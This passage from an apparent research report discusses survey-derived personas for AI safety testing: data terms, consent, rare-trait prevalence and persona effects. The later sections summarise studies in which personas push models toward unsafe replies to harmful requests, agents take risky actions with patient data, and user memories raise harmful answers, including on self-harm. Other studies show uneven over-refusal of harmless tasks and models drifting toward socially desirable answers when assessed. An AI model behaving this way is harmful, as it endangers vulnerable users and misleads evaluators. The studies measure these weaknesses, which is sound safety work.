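The rules for using survey data can depend as much on where the user got the copy as on which survey it is. NORC notes that users can also get General Social Survey data from ICPSR, the Roper Center and the University of California, Berkeley. Someone who downloads the file from ICPSR is not allowed to paste it into ChatGPT, while NORC's own terms do not address this.

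### Three ways to use a persona

**A hosted model.** Before sending Carol's persona to an AI company, a researcher has to find out whether the company keeps the prompt. This can be unclear even with a university licence. The University of Bremen (2025) describes a service that does not train models on users' input or store it on its own servers, but if users choose ChatGPT within that service, Microsoft reserves the right to store input for up to 30 days to prevent misuse. ICPSR's Type 1 covers retention for any purpose, so on a plain reading it includes this storage. The researcher would need a contract that excludes even temporary logs.

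Rewriting the record as prose does not avoid these rules, because a description of one respondent is still person-level data. It is unclear whether putting World Values Survey data in a prompt counts as redistribution, so a cautious researcher would ask the data provider, especially before sending thousands of records.

Most archives object to sending data to a company, and running an open model locally avoids this. The Slovenian social science archive, ADP, bars public online tools for its scientific-use files but permits AI analysis on the user's own computer. ICPSR is stricter. Its third type requires isolation from the internet, so a local model on an ordinary office laptop doesn't clearly qualify. The Health and Retirement Study currently refuses local use as well. The GDPR still applies to local processing of personal data, and running the model locally doesn't change what respondents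 agreed to.

**A published collection of personas** is the most difficult of the three, because anyone can copy it and send it to any model. If every persona lists a respondent's answers in a fixed template, a reader can turn the text back into rows of data, so publishing the collection is much the same as publishing the microdata. The German persona collection started from an openly available file, but many surveys do not permit such a release.

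The Social Science Data Editors, who check the data behind journal articles, keep a dated table of providers' terms. According to the table, the Demographic and Health Surveys ban redistributing individual records "either directly or within any tool/dashboard", which would presumably include an app that serves personas. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics forbids users from passing on even extracts they have made themselves, but they can deposit them in its repository. ICPSR considers requests to redistribute its data and may charge a fee. It asks, among other things, whether the product benefits researchers generally and offers something that ICPSR does not.

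A safer option is to publish the program that builds the personas without the data. The European Values Study's *Building the IVS 1981-2022* has users download two surveys' files separately and then run a published script to merge them. A persona collection could work the same way, with each user accepting the survey's terms before building the personas. This works best when the program fills in templates. If a model writes the personas instead, a second run may produce different text, and users would need permission to send the records to a hosted model.

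### Withdrawal

The World Values Survey's interviewers must let respondents withdraw at any stage of the research. Under the ICC/ESOMAR code, researchers must delete the data of anyone who withdraws, if this is feasible and does not compromise results they have already collected or analysed. They must also respect a request not to use someone's data for other purposes. Similarly, the GDPR does not let a person insist on erasure if it would seriously impair the research.

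In practice, few survey respondents can withdraw their data from a persona. Once the organisers have deleted names and addresses, as the Australian team promised to do, nobody can tell which row is Carol's, so the anonymity that protects her also prevents her from withdrawing her record. The organisers of a standing panel still know who their members are and can ask them about simulation in the next questionnaire. If a member objects, the organisers can remove the record from future versions of the file, and a script that builds personas from the current version will leave the member out. However, the organisers cannot recall copies of a published collection.

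### Harm to people who never took part

Consent covers the respondent, but a persona usually represents many other people. NORC tells participants that each of them represents 93,000 people. If a model gives Catholic personas the views of atheists, as several models did on retirement income, the error misrepresents millions of Catholics who never took the survey. A ministry or company that relied on those personas could misjudge what Catholics need.

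The GDPR and the Common Rule do little to address harm to groups. The GDPR protects only identifiable individuals. Under the Common Rule, ethics boards are told not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the study's risks. Rothschild and colleagues, however, argue that errors that fall mainly on particular groups violate the principle of justice in research ethics and can misdirect public resources.

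Researchers can do more to address the problem by auditing the model for each group they report on than by seeking more consent from respondents, who can't agree on behalf of everyone like them. The ICC/ESOMAR code supports this approach by requiring researchers to reflect the target group as accurately as possible and to be open about gaps.

### What the professional codes require

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) changed its code in June 2026. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), digital twins and other generated answers are not research "participants", and members should not call data created through AI a "poll" or "survey". Members must disclose how they generated the answers, how many humans responded, what task the AI performed and at which steps researchers validated its output. Rothschild and colleagues, whose task force proposed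 the AI disclosures, advise against reporting the number of simulated respondents, because researchers can increase it at will and it is therefore a poor guide to quality. In their model statement for a synthetic study, they also note that a margin of error is not possible.

ESOMAR's members must follow the ICC/ESOMAR code, which was revised in 2025. They must tell clients about any use of synthetic personas and how much human oversight there is. When they publish findings, they must disclose any AI or synthetic data that played a significant role. Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO 20252* reports that ISO 20252, the international standard for research agencies, gained requirements on AI and automation in 2026, and that more than 400 agencies are certified to the standard.

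Both codes also have rules on the records behind the personas. AAPOR's members must follow the rules of data owners, so a member who breaches an archive's terms also breaches professional ethics. Before releasing information about participants, members must consider whether readily available AI tools could identify those participants. The ICC/ESOMAR code forbids reusing personal data for a purpose that the original collection specifically excluded. The Australian promise of 2012 would probably count as such an exclusion, if the records still qualify as personal data.

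Most of these disclosures go to clients and readers, and survey respondents may never learn that their answers were used to build personas. Rothschild and colleagues recommend a separate consent item for novel or riskier uses of AI, with a chance to opt out where feasible. A survey could add a consent item on simulation and record each answer in its microdata, so that researchers would know which respondents had agreed to this use.

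## How risky traits are spread across a population and what simulation does to them

The people who matter most in a safety test are often rare in a survey. Out of every 1,000 American adults, about 25 think political violence is usually or always justified, and about 50 have seriously thought about suicide in the past year. Even if a model simulated everyone else perfectly, an evaluator would not learn how an assistant would treat these people. Risky traits include dispositions to harm others, such as accepting violence, manipulating people or taking high risks. They also include vulnerabilities, such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, problem gambling or isolation.

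### Which traits surveys measure

Surveys measure acceptance of violence fairly well, at least in the United States. For *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,248 adults from a panel recruited at random from postal addresses. They defined violence as physical force that could cause pain or injury, and asked whether it is justified "in general" to advance an important political objective that the respondent supports. Of the respondents, 74.5% chose "never", 21.8% "sometimes" and 2.5% "usually" or "always".

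Manipulative and callous people are harder to count. Psychologists study them through the Dark Triad, which consists of narcissism (a grandiose view of oneself), Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation of others) and psychopathy (callousness towards others). The Short Dark Triad questionnaire measures each trait with nine statements. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave it to 318 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, along with tests of empathy, risk-taking, moral choice and lying. They studied how the traits relate to each other and did not estimate how common they are. Paid volunteers would be a poor sample for such an estimate.

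For vulnerabilities, the best figures come from specialised surveys. In the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, 5.0% of adults in 2023 said they had seriously thought about trying to kill themselves in the past 12 months. The Gambling Survey for Great Britain asks nine questions, such as whether people have bet more than they could afford to lose. In 2023, 2.5% of adults scored at least 8 out of 27, the usual threshold for problem gambling. Earlier health surveys in England used the same questions and found well under 1%. Method may explain part of the gap, since gamblers may be more willing to answer a gambling survey, and people may be franker online than with an interviewer in their home.

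The general surveys behind most personas cover little about risky traits. The World Values Survey asks whether suicide and violence against other people can ever be justified, but this measures respondents' moral views rather than their own thoughts or conduct. The European Social Survey has one item on liking adventure and risk, and another on how often people meet friends, which is a rough measure of isolation. Neither survey's core questionnaire covers respondents' own suicidal thoughts, gambling problems or Dark Triad traits. A yes-or-no question about delusions would miss many people who have them, because they don't regard their beliefs as false. An evaluator who wants a persona with one of these traits usually has to add the trait to a respondent's record, so the trait doesn't come from the respondent.

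### Where to draw the line

Most risky traits are matters of degree, so their prevalence depends on where the researcher draws the line. Wintemute and colleagues' survey gives very different figures depending on the question and the cut-off:

| What counts as the trait | Share of adults in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Very or completely willing to kill someone for a political objective | 1.8% |
| Violence usually or always justified in general | 2.5% |
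| Violence at least sometimes justified in general | 24.3% |
| Violence usually or always justified for at least one of 20 objectives | 35.6% |

The last figure is so high partly because it combines 20 questions. The highest figure for any single objective was 14.3%, for stopping illegal immigration. Adding objectives can only raise the total, which in the 2024 survey was 26.2% for 17 objectives and 32.3% for 20. Some respondents may also have had lawful force in mind, for instance some of the 11.9% who approved of violence "to reinforce the police".

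Vague questions can also inflate the figures. Ryan Kennedy of Ohio State University used AI to get fuller responses than a traditional poll does, according to IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025). Almost 15% of respondents said violence could sometimes be justified, he writes in a TribLive commentary, but only about 3% were thinking of the United States today. Others had in mind the American Revolution or the French Resistance. Questions about specific acts give similarly low figures. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a study of antidemocratic attitudes in the American public, found that 3% supported politically motivated assault and 1.7% murder.

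The narrow definitions are more useful for an AI safety test. A persona who thinks the American Revolution was justified poses no special risk, and counting such personas as violent would fill the high-risk group with ordinary users.

The prevalence of high Dark Triad scores can depend entirely on the cut-off. If scores follow a normal distribution and the researcher calls everyone more than two standard deviations above the average "high", 2.3% of any population will count as high. With a cut-off of one and a half standard deviations, 6.7% will.

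### Why surveys overcount rare traits

Some respondents don't read the questions. If a share $c$ of them answers yes or no at random, and a share $t$ of everyone else truly has the trait, then

$$\text{reported share} = (1-c)\,t + \frac{c}{2}.$$

With $t$ at 1% and $c$ at 3%, the survey estimate is about 2.5%. Careless respondents account for 1.5 points of that, or about 60% of the yes answers. The same carelessness would barely affect the estimate for a common trait, raising it from 40% to 40.3%, for example. When a trait is rare, many people without it could say yes by mistake, but few people have it and could mistakenly say no. The Polarization Research Lab likewise points out that most kinds of measurement error push estimates of a rare phenomenon upwards.

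Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, measured bogus responses for Pew with questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no. The 11,114 respondents came from an online marketplace where anyone can sign up to take surveys for small rewards. Of these, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, 8% said they had served on a rare class of icebreaker, and 18% failed at least one of four such questions.

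Bogus respondents can inflate estimates of very rare traits even in polls that recruit randomly offline, as the large social surveys do. Mercer says such polls are generally immune to these respondents, which is reassuring for survey personas with more common traits. But in an earlier Pew study, between 1% and 2% of people in randomly recruited panels said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. If 1% of a sample says yes to everything, a trait that 1% of people have will appear to have a prevalence of about 2%.

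The figure for willingness to kill could therefore be well above the true one. Suppose 2% of Wintemute and colleagues' respondents picked at random among the four answers, from "not willing" to "completely willing". Half of them would choose one of the top two, accounting for 1 of the 1.8 percentage points. Those careless respondents could account for at most 2 of the 35.6 points for the broadest measure, so the problem with that measure is mainly its definition.

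The strongest evidence that noise can inflate estimates of a risky trait comes from four experiments in 2021. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) had 4,904 Americans read about a specific violent act, then checked their attention by asking which state it happened in. In the first experiment, 31% didn't know. Earlier researchers often used a scale with five answers, four of which counted as support for violence. On that scale, if those 31% answered at random and nobody actually supported violence, 24.8% of respondents would still count as supporters. The median published estimate was 18.5%, while the median of Westwood and colleagues' own estimates was 2.9%. Most of the experiments used online panels with quotas, so inattention is probably rarer in a random sample.

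Careless answers do more damage to personas than to totals. A statistician can subtract an estimated error from a percentage, but an evaluator who builds personas from the records with a yes answer will include the careless ones. In the example with 1% true prevalence, 61 of every 100 "violent" personas would be based on people who hadn't read the question. Their other answers, including their demographics, would also be unreliable. Mercer found that bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be under 30 or Hispanic, so a collection built from an opt-in survey could falsely associate these groups with rare and dangerous traits.

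Screening can remove many of these records. In Mercer's survey, 7% of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary questions. Removing those who failed the trap questions reduced this share to 1%. But keeping only people whom Pew could match to a voter file raised the share to 12%, mainly because many honest people had declined to give their names and addresses.

### People who hide a trait

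The opposite error is concealment. People may deny having suicidal thoughts or a gambling problem because they are ashamed or fear the consequences. If 40% of the people with a trait deny it, a survey will measure a true prevalence of 1% as 0.6%.

Concealment and carelessness can occur in the same survey, and they only partly cancel out. If 1% of people have a trait, 40% of them deny it and 3% of all respondents answer yes or no at random, the survey reports a prevalence of about 2.1%, twice the true figure. It still misses about 40% of the people with the trait, and about 72% of the yes answers are random. Even if the errors cancelled exactly, many of the people counted would not have the trait, so the correct total would not help someone choose records for personas.

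Survey researchers reduce concealment by promising anonymity, using neutral wording, or asking what other people would think or do. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* cites research showing that such indirect questions make answers less socially desirable. These answers can improve an estimate for the population, but they are less useful for building personas because they don't reliably show whether the respondent has the trait. Someone who says that "most people" in their position would consider violence may be speaking for themselves or may just have a low opinion of others.

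### How a narrower spread removes the extremes

Simulated answers often vary less than people's, which removes respondents at the extremes first. If the standard deviation of simulated answers is a fraction $s$ of the human one, a cut-off $k$ human standard deviations above the average is $k/s$ simulated standard deviations above it. When $s$ is 0.8, a cut-off of 2 becomes 2.5, and the share of respondents beyond it falls from 2.3% to 0.6%.

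| Distance above the human average | People per 10,000 | Simulated respondents per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 standard deviation | 1,587 | 1,056 |
| More than 2 | 228 | 62 |
| More than 3 | 13 | 1 |

This illustrative calculation assumes that the trait follows a normal distribution and that the model gets the average right. But many risky traits are lopsided, with most people at or near zero. If the model's average is half a standard deviation too low, an error as large as some models have made, the 2.3% falls to 0.09%. If the average is too high by the same amount, the 2.3% rises to 3.0%, so the simulation has too many extreme people despite its narrow spread.

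A simulated spread 0.8 times the human one is realistic for current methods. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three open models Taiwanese voters' answers to 28 survey questions from 2024 and had the models predict each person's answers to 14 others. The simulated spread averaged 0.85, 0.84 and 0.67 times the human one for the three models. At 0.67, the share beyond two human standard deviations would be only 0.14%.

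The spread was much narrower on the question closest to a risky trait, which asked about a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament or elections. The simulated respondents' answers had only 0.32 to 0.46 of the human spread, even though the prompts included how the whole population had answered. But on independence from or unification with China, two of the models produced a wider spread of answers than people did.

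Other methods share this weakness with language models. A random forest trained on real Taiwanese answers had an average spread of 0.72, and only 0.20 on the question about a strong leader. Any method that predicts each person's most likely answer tends to leave out rare answers. Such predictions are sensible if the goal is to be right about as many individuals as possible, but they produce a poor population for safety testing.

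### When models give the respectable answer

Models may also avoid undesirable answers because developers train them not to express harmful views. This training may still affect a model's answers when it plays a persona who holds such views. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* tested this idea on ten questions from the American National Election Studies, on topics such as refugees, gun control and gay marriage. GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama models gave the more socially approved answer too often.

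Asking "what would this respondent think" instead of "what do you think", along with other small wording changes, brought two of the three models closer to the human answers. Most of the improvements were too uneven to expect on other questions. The third-person wording alone reliably reduced the drift towards approved answers for the smaller Llama model and GPT-4.1-mini.

The study is only indirect evidence about risky traits. The approved answer was also the more left-leaning one on every question where the researchers could tell which answer leaned left, so a political lean could explain much of the result. None of the questions was about hurting anyone, and the models are no longer current.

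*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) had models play fictional characters at four moral levels, from paragons to villains, and found that their performances became less faithful as the characters became less moral. Deceitful and manipulative characters were the hardest to play, and the models often replaced their scheming with crude aggression. If this carries over to simulated users, it is a serious problem for safety tests, because a real swindler would be polite and therefore harder for an assistant to recognise than one who shouts threats.

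Fictional villains differ from survey respondents, most of whom don't want to seem villainous, but the result fits findings on personality tests. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work showing that models shift their answers towards the socially desirable end when they can infer that they are being assessed. People do this too. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) adapts a method from human research by instructing models to make a good or a bad impression as they fill in Dark Triad scales, for instance in a job selection or a legal evaluation. An evaluator could use the same comparison to check whether a persona's dark answers depend on the person described or on the setting in the prompt.

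Safety training is probably only part of the explanation. When Ku and colleagues removed their models' tendency to refuse requests, the effect varied widely between model families. Lulla and colleagues got models to give much darker answers by training them on a few dozen questionnaire items, so the models could give such answers but did not by default.

### Traits that occur together

People often have several risky traits at once, and the combination can matter more than each trait alone. An assistant needs to respond differently to someone who is lonely, gambles heavily and thinks about suicide than to three people who each have one of these problems. If two traits each affect 2% of people and are unrelated, 4 people in 10,000 have both. If half of those with one trait also have the other, 100 do. Only a survey that measures both traits in the same people can show which figure is right.

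Drawing each of a persona's attributes separately erases the links between them. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* deliberately drew eight background attributes independently, and acknowledges that some of the resulting profiles may be implausible. This does little harm when estimating a national average, but it would make people with several problems far too rare in the simulated population.

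Careless respondents create the opposite error, because someone who answers at random will often claim two rare traits together. Suppose two unrelated traits each have a true prevalence of 1%, and 3% of respondents answer at random. About 0.76% of respondents will appear to have both traits, although the true figure is 0.01%, and almost all of them will have answered at random. In a real case, Westwood and colleagues found that inattentive respondents made the association between support for violence and its supposed correlates appear four times as strong.

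Noise can even link a trait to a political party. In Mercer's survey after the 2024 election, people who said yes to almost everything favoured Donald Trump by 30 points. In an earlier study that asked about the 2020 election, such people favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer attributes this to many of them picking the winner. An evaluator who used the 2024 records without screening them might conclude that people with rare and dangerous traits tend to vote Republican.

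The Dark Triad shows why an evaluator shouldn't assume that related traits always occur together. In Lulla and colleagues' human data, Machiavellianism and psychopathy were more closely related to each other than to narcissism. The other measures predicted about 54% of the variation in psychopathy, with low empathy contributing most to the prediction, and 26% of the variation in Machiavellianism. For narcissism, they predicted no better than guessing the average. The estimates are rough because the sample was small, but a persona that combines all three traits would describe many narcissists badly. The risk-taking tasks also added little, so a manipulative persona shouldn't automatically be a reckless risk-taker.

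Lulla and colleagues' data only partly support their emphasis on enjoyment of other people's suffering as the deficit that connects the three traits. In the analysis meant to replicate an earlier finding of this connection, lack of sympathy had the strongest links, followed by psychopathy and then enjoyment of suffering.

Models are likely to get these combinations wrong because of over-determination, which makes traits correlate too strongly. Coverage scores can reveal missing kinds of people, but *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* notes that they apply only to the questions and groups tested. A good score on political opinions therefore doesn't show whether a simulated population includes lonely gamblers.

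### Why a group average doesn't describe its members

Some groups have higher rates of a risky trait than others, but giving the trait to every persona from such a group can misrepresent many of its members. In Wintemute and colleagues' survey, 52.2% of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of the 20 objectives, compared with 32.1% of strong Democrats. Assuming that every MAGA Republican holds this view and no strong Democrat does would misclassify about 48% of the first group and 32% of the second.

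The inference is even worse for rare traits. Suppose 4% of a small group and 1% of everyone else accept violence. The group's rate is four times as high, yet 96% of its members don't have the trait. If the group makes up a tenth of the population, about 69% of the people who accept violence are outside it. An evaluator who gave the trait only to personas from this group would miss most of the people who have it.

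The group differences a model produces are an even weaker basis for assigning traits. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether the groups that disagree most in reality also disagree most in simulation. On moral dilemmas, the correlation for one large Llama model was about −0.30, so groups that differed more in reality tended to differ less in the simulation. If an evaluator writes only "young man" in a persona, the persona's attitude to violence will reflect the model's associations with young men, not anything a respondent reported.

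## What personas change in a model's safety behaviour

Adding a persona to a prompt can change how a model behaves on a safety test, even if the test's questions stay the same. A reckless answer can be in character if the model is answering as the person described, but it is a fault if the model is serving that person as a user. Studies of "persona effects" cover both cases, and it is not always clear which one a study tested.

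### A benchmark built from three surveys

Tehenan, Chamoun and Vlachos (2025) built MTPA (MultiTask Personalization Assessment) to run alignment tests with survey personas. They pooled the World Values Survey, the European Values Study and the General Social Survey, then sampled 50,000 profiles, stratified by region, age and gender to keep the proportions of the original data. They describe the sample as an approximation of the world's population, which it can't be without weights for country size. They then chose 33 traits, of which 10 are background facts, such as age, country and education, and 23 are values, such as the importance of religion to the person and whether children should learn obedience.

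The model answers each question with and without the persona. If $S$ is the model's score on a benchmark, the persona effect of a persona $T$ is

$$\Delta(T) = S_{\text{with } T} - S_{\text{without}}.$$

The main results come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the personas' results by country in the lower rows.

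| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| All personas | 0.865 | 0.788 | 0.777 | 0.422 |
| Persona effect | +0.065 | −0.112 | +0.077 | −0.078 |
| Brazil | 0.878 | 0.800 | 0.789 | 0.456 |
| Canada | 0.878 | 0.789 | 0.767 | 0.422 |
| China | 0.840 | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.350 |
| Colombia | 0.856 | 0.800 | 0.778 | 0.422 |
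| France | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.400 |
| India | 0.882 | 0.800 | 0.782 | 0.455 |
| Kenya | 0.850 | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.560 |
| Mexico | 0.873 | 0.800 | 0.709 | 0.427 |
| Morocco | 0.890 | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.340 |
| Ukraine | 0.850 | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.390 |

These figures probably rest on only ten of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. Neither the paper's main text nor its appendix gives the number used, but every score without a persona is a multiple of 0.1. All forty country scores are also consistent with 9, 10 or 11 personas per country answering ten questions each, for a total of 100 personas. Adding up the correct answers on that assumption reproduces the overall scores of GPT-5, Gemini and Llama exactly. For GPT-4o it gives 0.798, but the paper reports 0.788. The published figure looks like an error, since it is lower than the model's scores for both female (0.796) and male (0.800) personas.

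With ten questions, one different answer in the run without a persona would change the persona effect by 0.1. GPT-4o apparently got nine questions right without a persona and eight with nearly every persona, whichever country the persona came from. The country results don't form a pattern either, since Morocco has GPT-5's best score and Llama's worst. These results give little support to the abstract's claim of "hidden pockets of degraded factuality", and Tehenan and colleagues conclude in the main text that demographic details do not fundamentally alter factual accuracy.

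The largest persona effect, +0.176, was on BBQ, a test for social stereotypes. It is unclear whether this is an improvement, because the paper defines a bias score as the share of stereotypical answers, which would make a higher score worse, but presents the country results on BBQ as performance. With personas, Gemini scored between 0.700 (Canada) and 0.800 (India) on BBQ, and between 0.755 (Mexico) and 0.800 (Morocco) on NormAd, a test of social norms. Gemini's scores for Mexico, Colombia and Morocco were higher on NormAd than on BBQ, as were those for Canada, France and Ukraine, which Tehenan and colleagues cite to suggest that NormAd may favour Western assumptions.

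The description of the data is also inconsistent. Tehenan and colleagues report over 200,000 profiles, but the three surveys they list add up to about 150,000 respondents. The main text names the General Social Survey as the third source, while the appendix names the International Social Survey Programme. These discrepancies hardly affect results from 100 personas, but they matter to anyone who wants to reuse the collection.

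The wording of the prompt is a bigger problem. The template in the methods section starts with "The user is", which would make the model that person's assistant. The example prompt in the results instead has the model "answering as" a 32-year-old Indian woman and keeping to her perspective throughout. Repeating a misconception may be good acting if the model is supposed to be her, since many real people believe it, but it is a failure if she is the user. The surveys did not ask her these questions, so nobody can check whether the real woman would give that answer. MTPA therefore supports only the conclusion that a persona can change some answers. None of its three tests contains a dangerous request, so it provides no evidence on whether personas make a model more willing to help with harm.

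### Models told to be someone

The largest effects come from the most extreme descriptions. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) gave five models personalities based on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each description listed adjectives for an extreme level of one trait. Descriptions of very low conscientiousness lowered the models' scores on safety benchmarks by 20 to 40 percentage points, and descriptions of high extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores by 4.6 to 9.4 points.

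The drop in safety scores for low conscientiousness is not very alarming, because scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also fell substantially, so the models were partly playing someone who gets questions wrong. One of the safety benchmarks, WMDP, measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and a lower score on it is hard to count as a loss of safety. A combined profile of a disagreeable, careless and anxious person gives better evidence of such a loss. It reduced scores on everyday moral questions by 26.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 22.0 for Llama 3 70B, while MMLU fell by less than 3. Even so, these were multiple-choice questions, and a model answering as a callous person should choose callous answers. Fitz and colleagues go too far when they write that their findings put all reported safety benchmark results into question. They also used a single style of prompt and acknowledge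 that small changes in wording could change the scores a lot.

Harmful requests are a more direct test, because a model can stay in character and still refuse. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) based 25 personas on the Big Five personality traits, including four Dark Triad types and a neutral one. They gave four models about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, such as violence, privacy and finance, and used a classifier to label unsafe replies. Averaged over the personas, the share of unsafe replies was 17.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 31.6% for Gemma 3 27B, and 25.2% and 28.9% for two sizes of Qwen3.5. Llama's rate without a persona was 3.3%, so the personas made it less safe. Two models that reason before answering still had rates of 15% to 18%.

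The ranking of personas from safest to most dangerous was similar in all four models, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. The average rates were much less stable. When the prompt also included five harmless conversations in the persona's style, Gemma's rate fell from 31.6% to 2.8%, but the smaller Qwen's fell only from 25.2% to 22.5%. Harmless examples also lowered Llama's rate slightly when there was no persona, so part of this drop comes from the examples. Evaluators can therefore rely on these results more for identifying risky traits than for estimating how much risk those traits add.

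Milder personas have smaller effects. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) in scenarios where nobody asks for anything harmful. In one, an agent that summarises patient records for a busy hospital could save time by sending the records to an outside service. The 21 agents tested took a risky action in 20.9% of scenarios on average. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 eight benign personas in 400 scenarios. Without a persona, it took a risky action in 20% of the scenarios.

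| Less cautious persona | Risky actions | More cautious persona | Risky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerates risk | 25.75% | Avoids risk | 17.00% |
| Puts itself first | 21.75% | Puts the public first | 17.00% |
| Thinks short-term | 20.00% | Thinks long-term | 17.25% |
| Flexible | 19.50% | Meticulous | 19.25% |

The gap between the risk-tolerant and risk-averse agents is 35 scenarios out of 400, which is too large to be chance. The flexible and meticulous agents differ by a single scenario. Changing only the settings that control the model's randomness moved the rate of risky actions between 18.5% and 20.5%, so effects of one or two percentage points mean little. The risk-averse persona and an explicit instruction to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour each brought the rate down to 17%. The instruction prevented risky actions in about 8% of the scenarios but caused new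 ones in about 5%. Chen and colleagues report only averages for the personas, which can hide many such changes in both directions.

Plain demographic descriptions, the kind closest to a short survey persona, seem to have mattered mainly in older models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested how often 16 open models, all from before 2025, refused harmless classification tasks when given one of 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. On average, the models refused 14.7% of requests to rate how offensive a text was, compared with 1.4% of requests to do a logic task. Llama 2 13B refused to rate offensiveness 87.4% of the time, but only about 12 percentage points of this came from the persona. The later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. Gemma 2 9B went against the trend, refusing 13.2% of the time, nearly all of it because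 of the persona.

Refusal rates also varied by persona, averaging 14.7% for a Black persona and 4.2% for an able-bodied one over the models and tasks. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues still conclude that earlier work overestimated persona effects, because the choice of model and task matters more. Uneven refusals can distort a simulated survey. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that refused to fill in a questionnaire about abortion, and it did so for 8% to 10% of 627 personas in each run. Over three runs, it refused at least once for 8.1% of white personas and 75% of those whose race was "Other".

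All of these effects may fade during a conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. They stopped each conversation at ten points and continued it from there with one of 450 safe or unsafe questions. At the start, models playing a character answered more unsafe questions and refused more safe ones than the same models without a character. As the conversation went on, they refused more unsafe questions and came close to their normal behaviour.

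When the user interviewed the character about its life, the model also began to refuse harmless questions more often. When the user asked for recipes and travel plans, it refused them less often, but the character faded faster. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's replies from the model's normal ones had fallen by 41%. Few real conversations last 100 rounds, so the full effect is rare in practice, but a test with one question can overstate how dangerous a role-playing model remains as the conversation continues. Simulated users may also lose their personas over time. If they do, the later part of a long test would show how an assistant responds to another model's default manner.

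### Assistants told who the user is

Ordinary facts about a user can make an assistant less safe. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, tested assistants that remember earlier conversations. The memories about ten users covered hobbies, work, routines and plans, and contained nothing harmful. For each harmful request, the assistant retrieved three memories. The researchers compared its replies with those the same model gave under the same general instructions but without user information. The table shows the share of harmful replies, and the last column gives the range across five memory systems.

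| Model | No memories | With memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The share rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. For requests about self-harm, DeepSeek-V3.2's share rose from 1% to between 20% and 40%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to "intent legitimation", in which a harmless fact about the user makes a harmful request look innocent. For example, if the assistant remembers that the user likes hiking, a request that would normally seem suspicious may pass as a question about campfires.

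Prompt length alone could also make a model less careful, and the comparison didn't include irrelevant text of the same length. But another experiment makes length unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as money worries or loneliness, to some users' histories. Harmful replies increased mainly for requests related to that theme and stayed level or fell for others. The effect also varied between users when the researchers rewrote the requests to suit each one. It was largest for a user who had lost family and friends and relied on the assistant emotionally, and smallest for one who mostly talked about daily routines. If this holds for real people, the assistant is least careful with a user who may be among the most vulnerable.

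One simple remedy was to have the assistant look for memories that might make the request seem legitimate, then remind it not to use them as a justification. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut harmful replies by about 27% on average across three memory systems. The assistant used its memories about as well as before in two of the systems, but noticeably worse in the third.

Many assistants will have no description of a user's character and must infer it from what the user writes. *The Company You Keep* (Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 192 messages in which a user describes manipulative, self-important or callous behaviour and asks for approval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the messages from items in the Short Dark Triad questionnaire, covering 64 situations at three levels of severity. Four models replied to the messages, and a fifth classified the replies, agreeing with human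 annotators on 83% of a sample.

The results are mostly reassuring. The models corrected the user in 90.4% of replies, were ambivalent in 5.1%, refused in 0.8% and reinforced the behaviour in only 3.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never reinforced it, and GPT-5 did so in less than 2% of cases for each trait. The failures were concentrated in mild cases. Qwen3-Next 80B corrected every message at the highest severity but reinforced 23.4% at the lowest.

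Some of these mild cases are debatable. In one, a user truthfully tells their parents about a brother's financial risks and a sister's impulsive spending, then asks the model whether it is natural that the parents trust the user more. Qwen and Llama agreed and praised the user, which the study counts as reinforcement. GPT-5 also agreed at first but then suggested fairer ways to talk about the siblings, which the study counts as correction. A reader who thinks the user did nothing wrong would see less of a gap between the models. Henestrosa and colleagues deliberately made the mildest messages morally ambiguous, so the 23.4% figure depends heavily on which behaviour one considers wrong.

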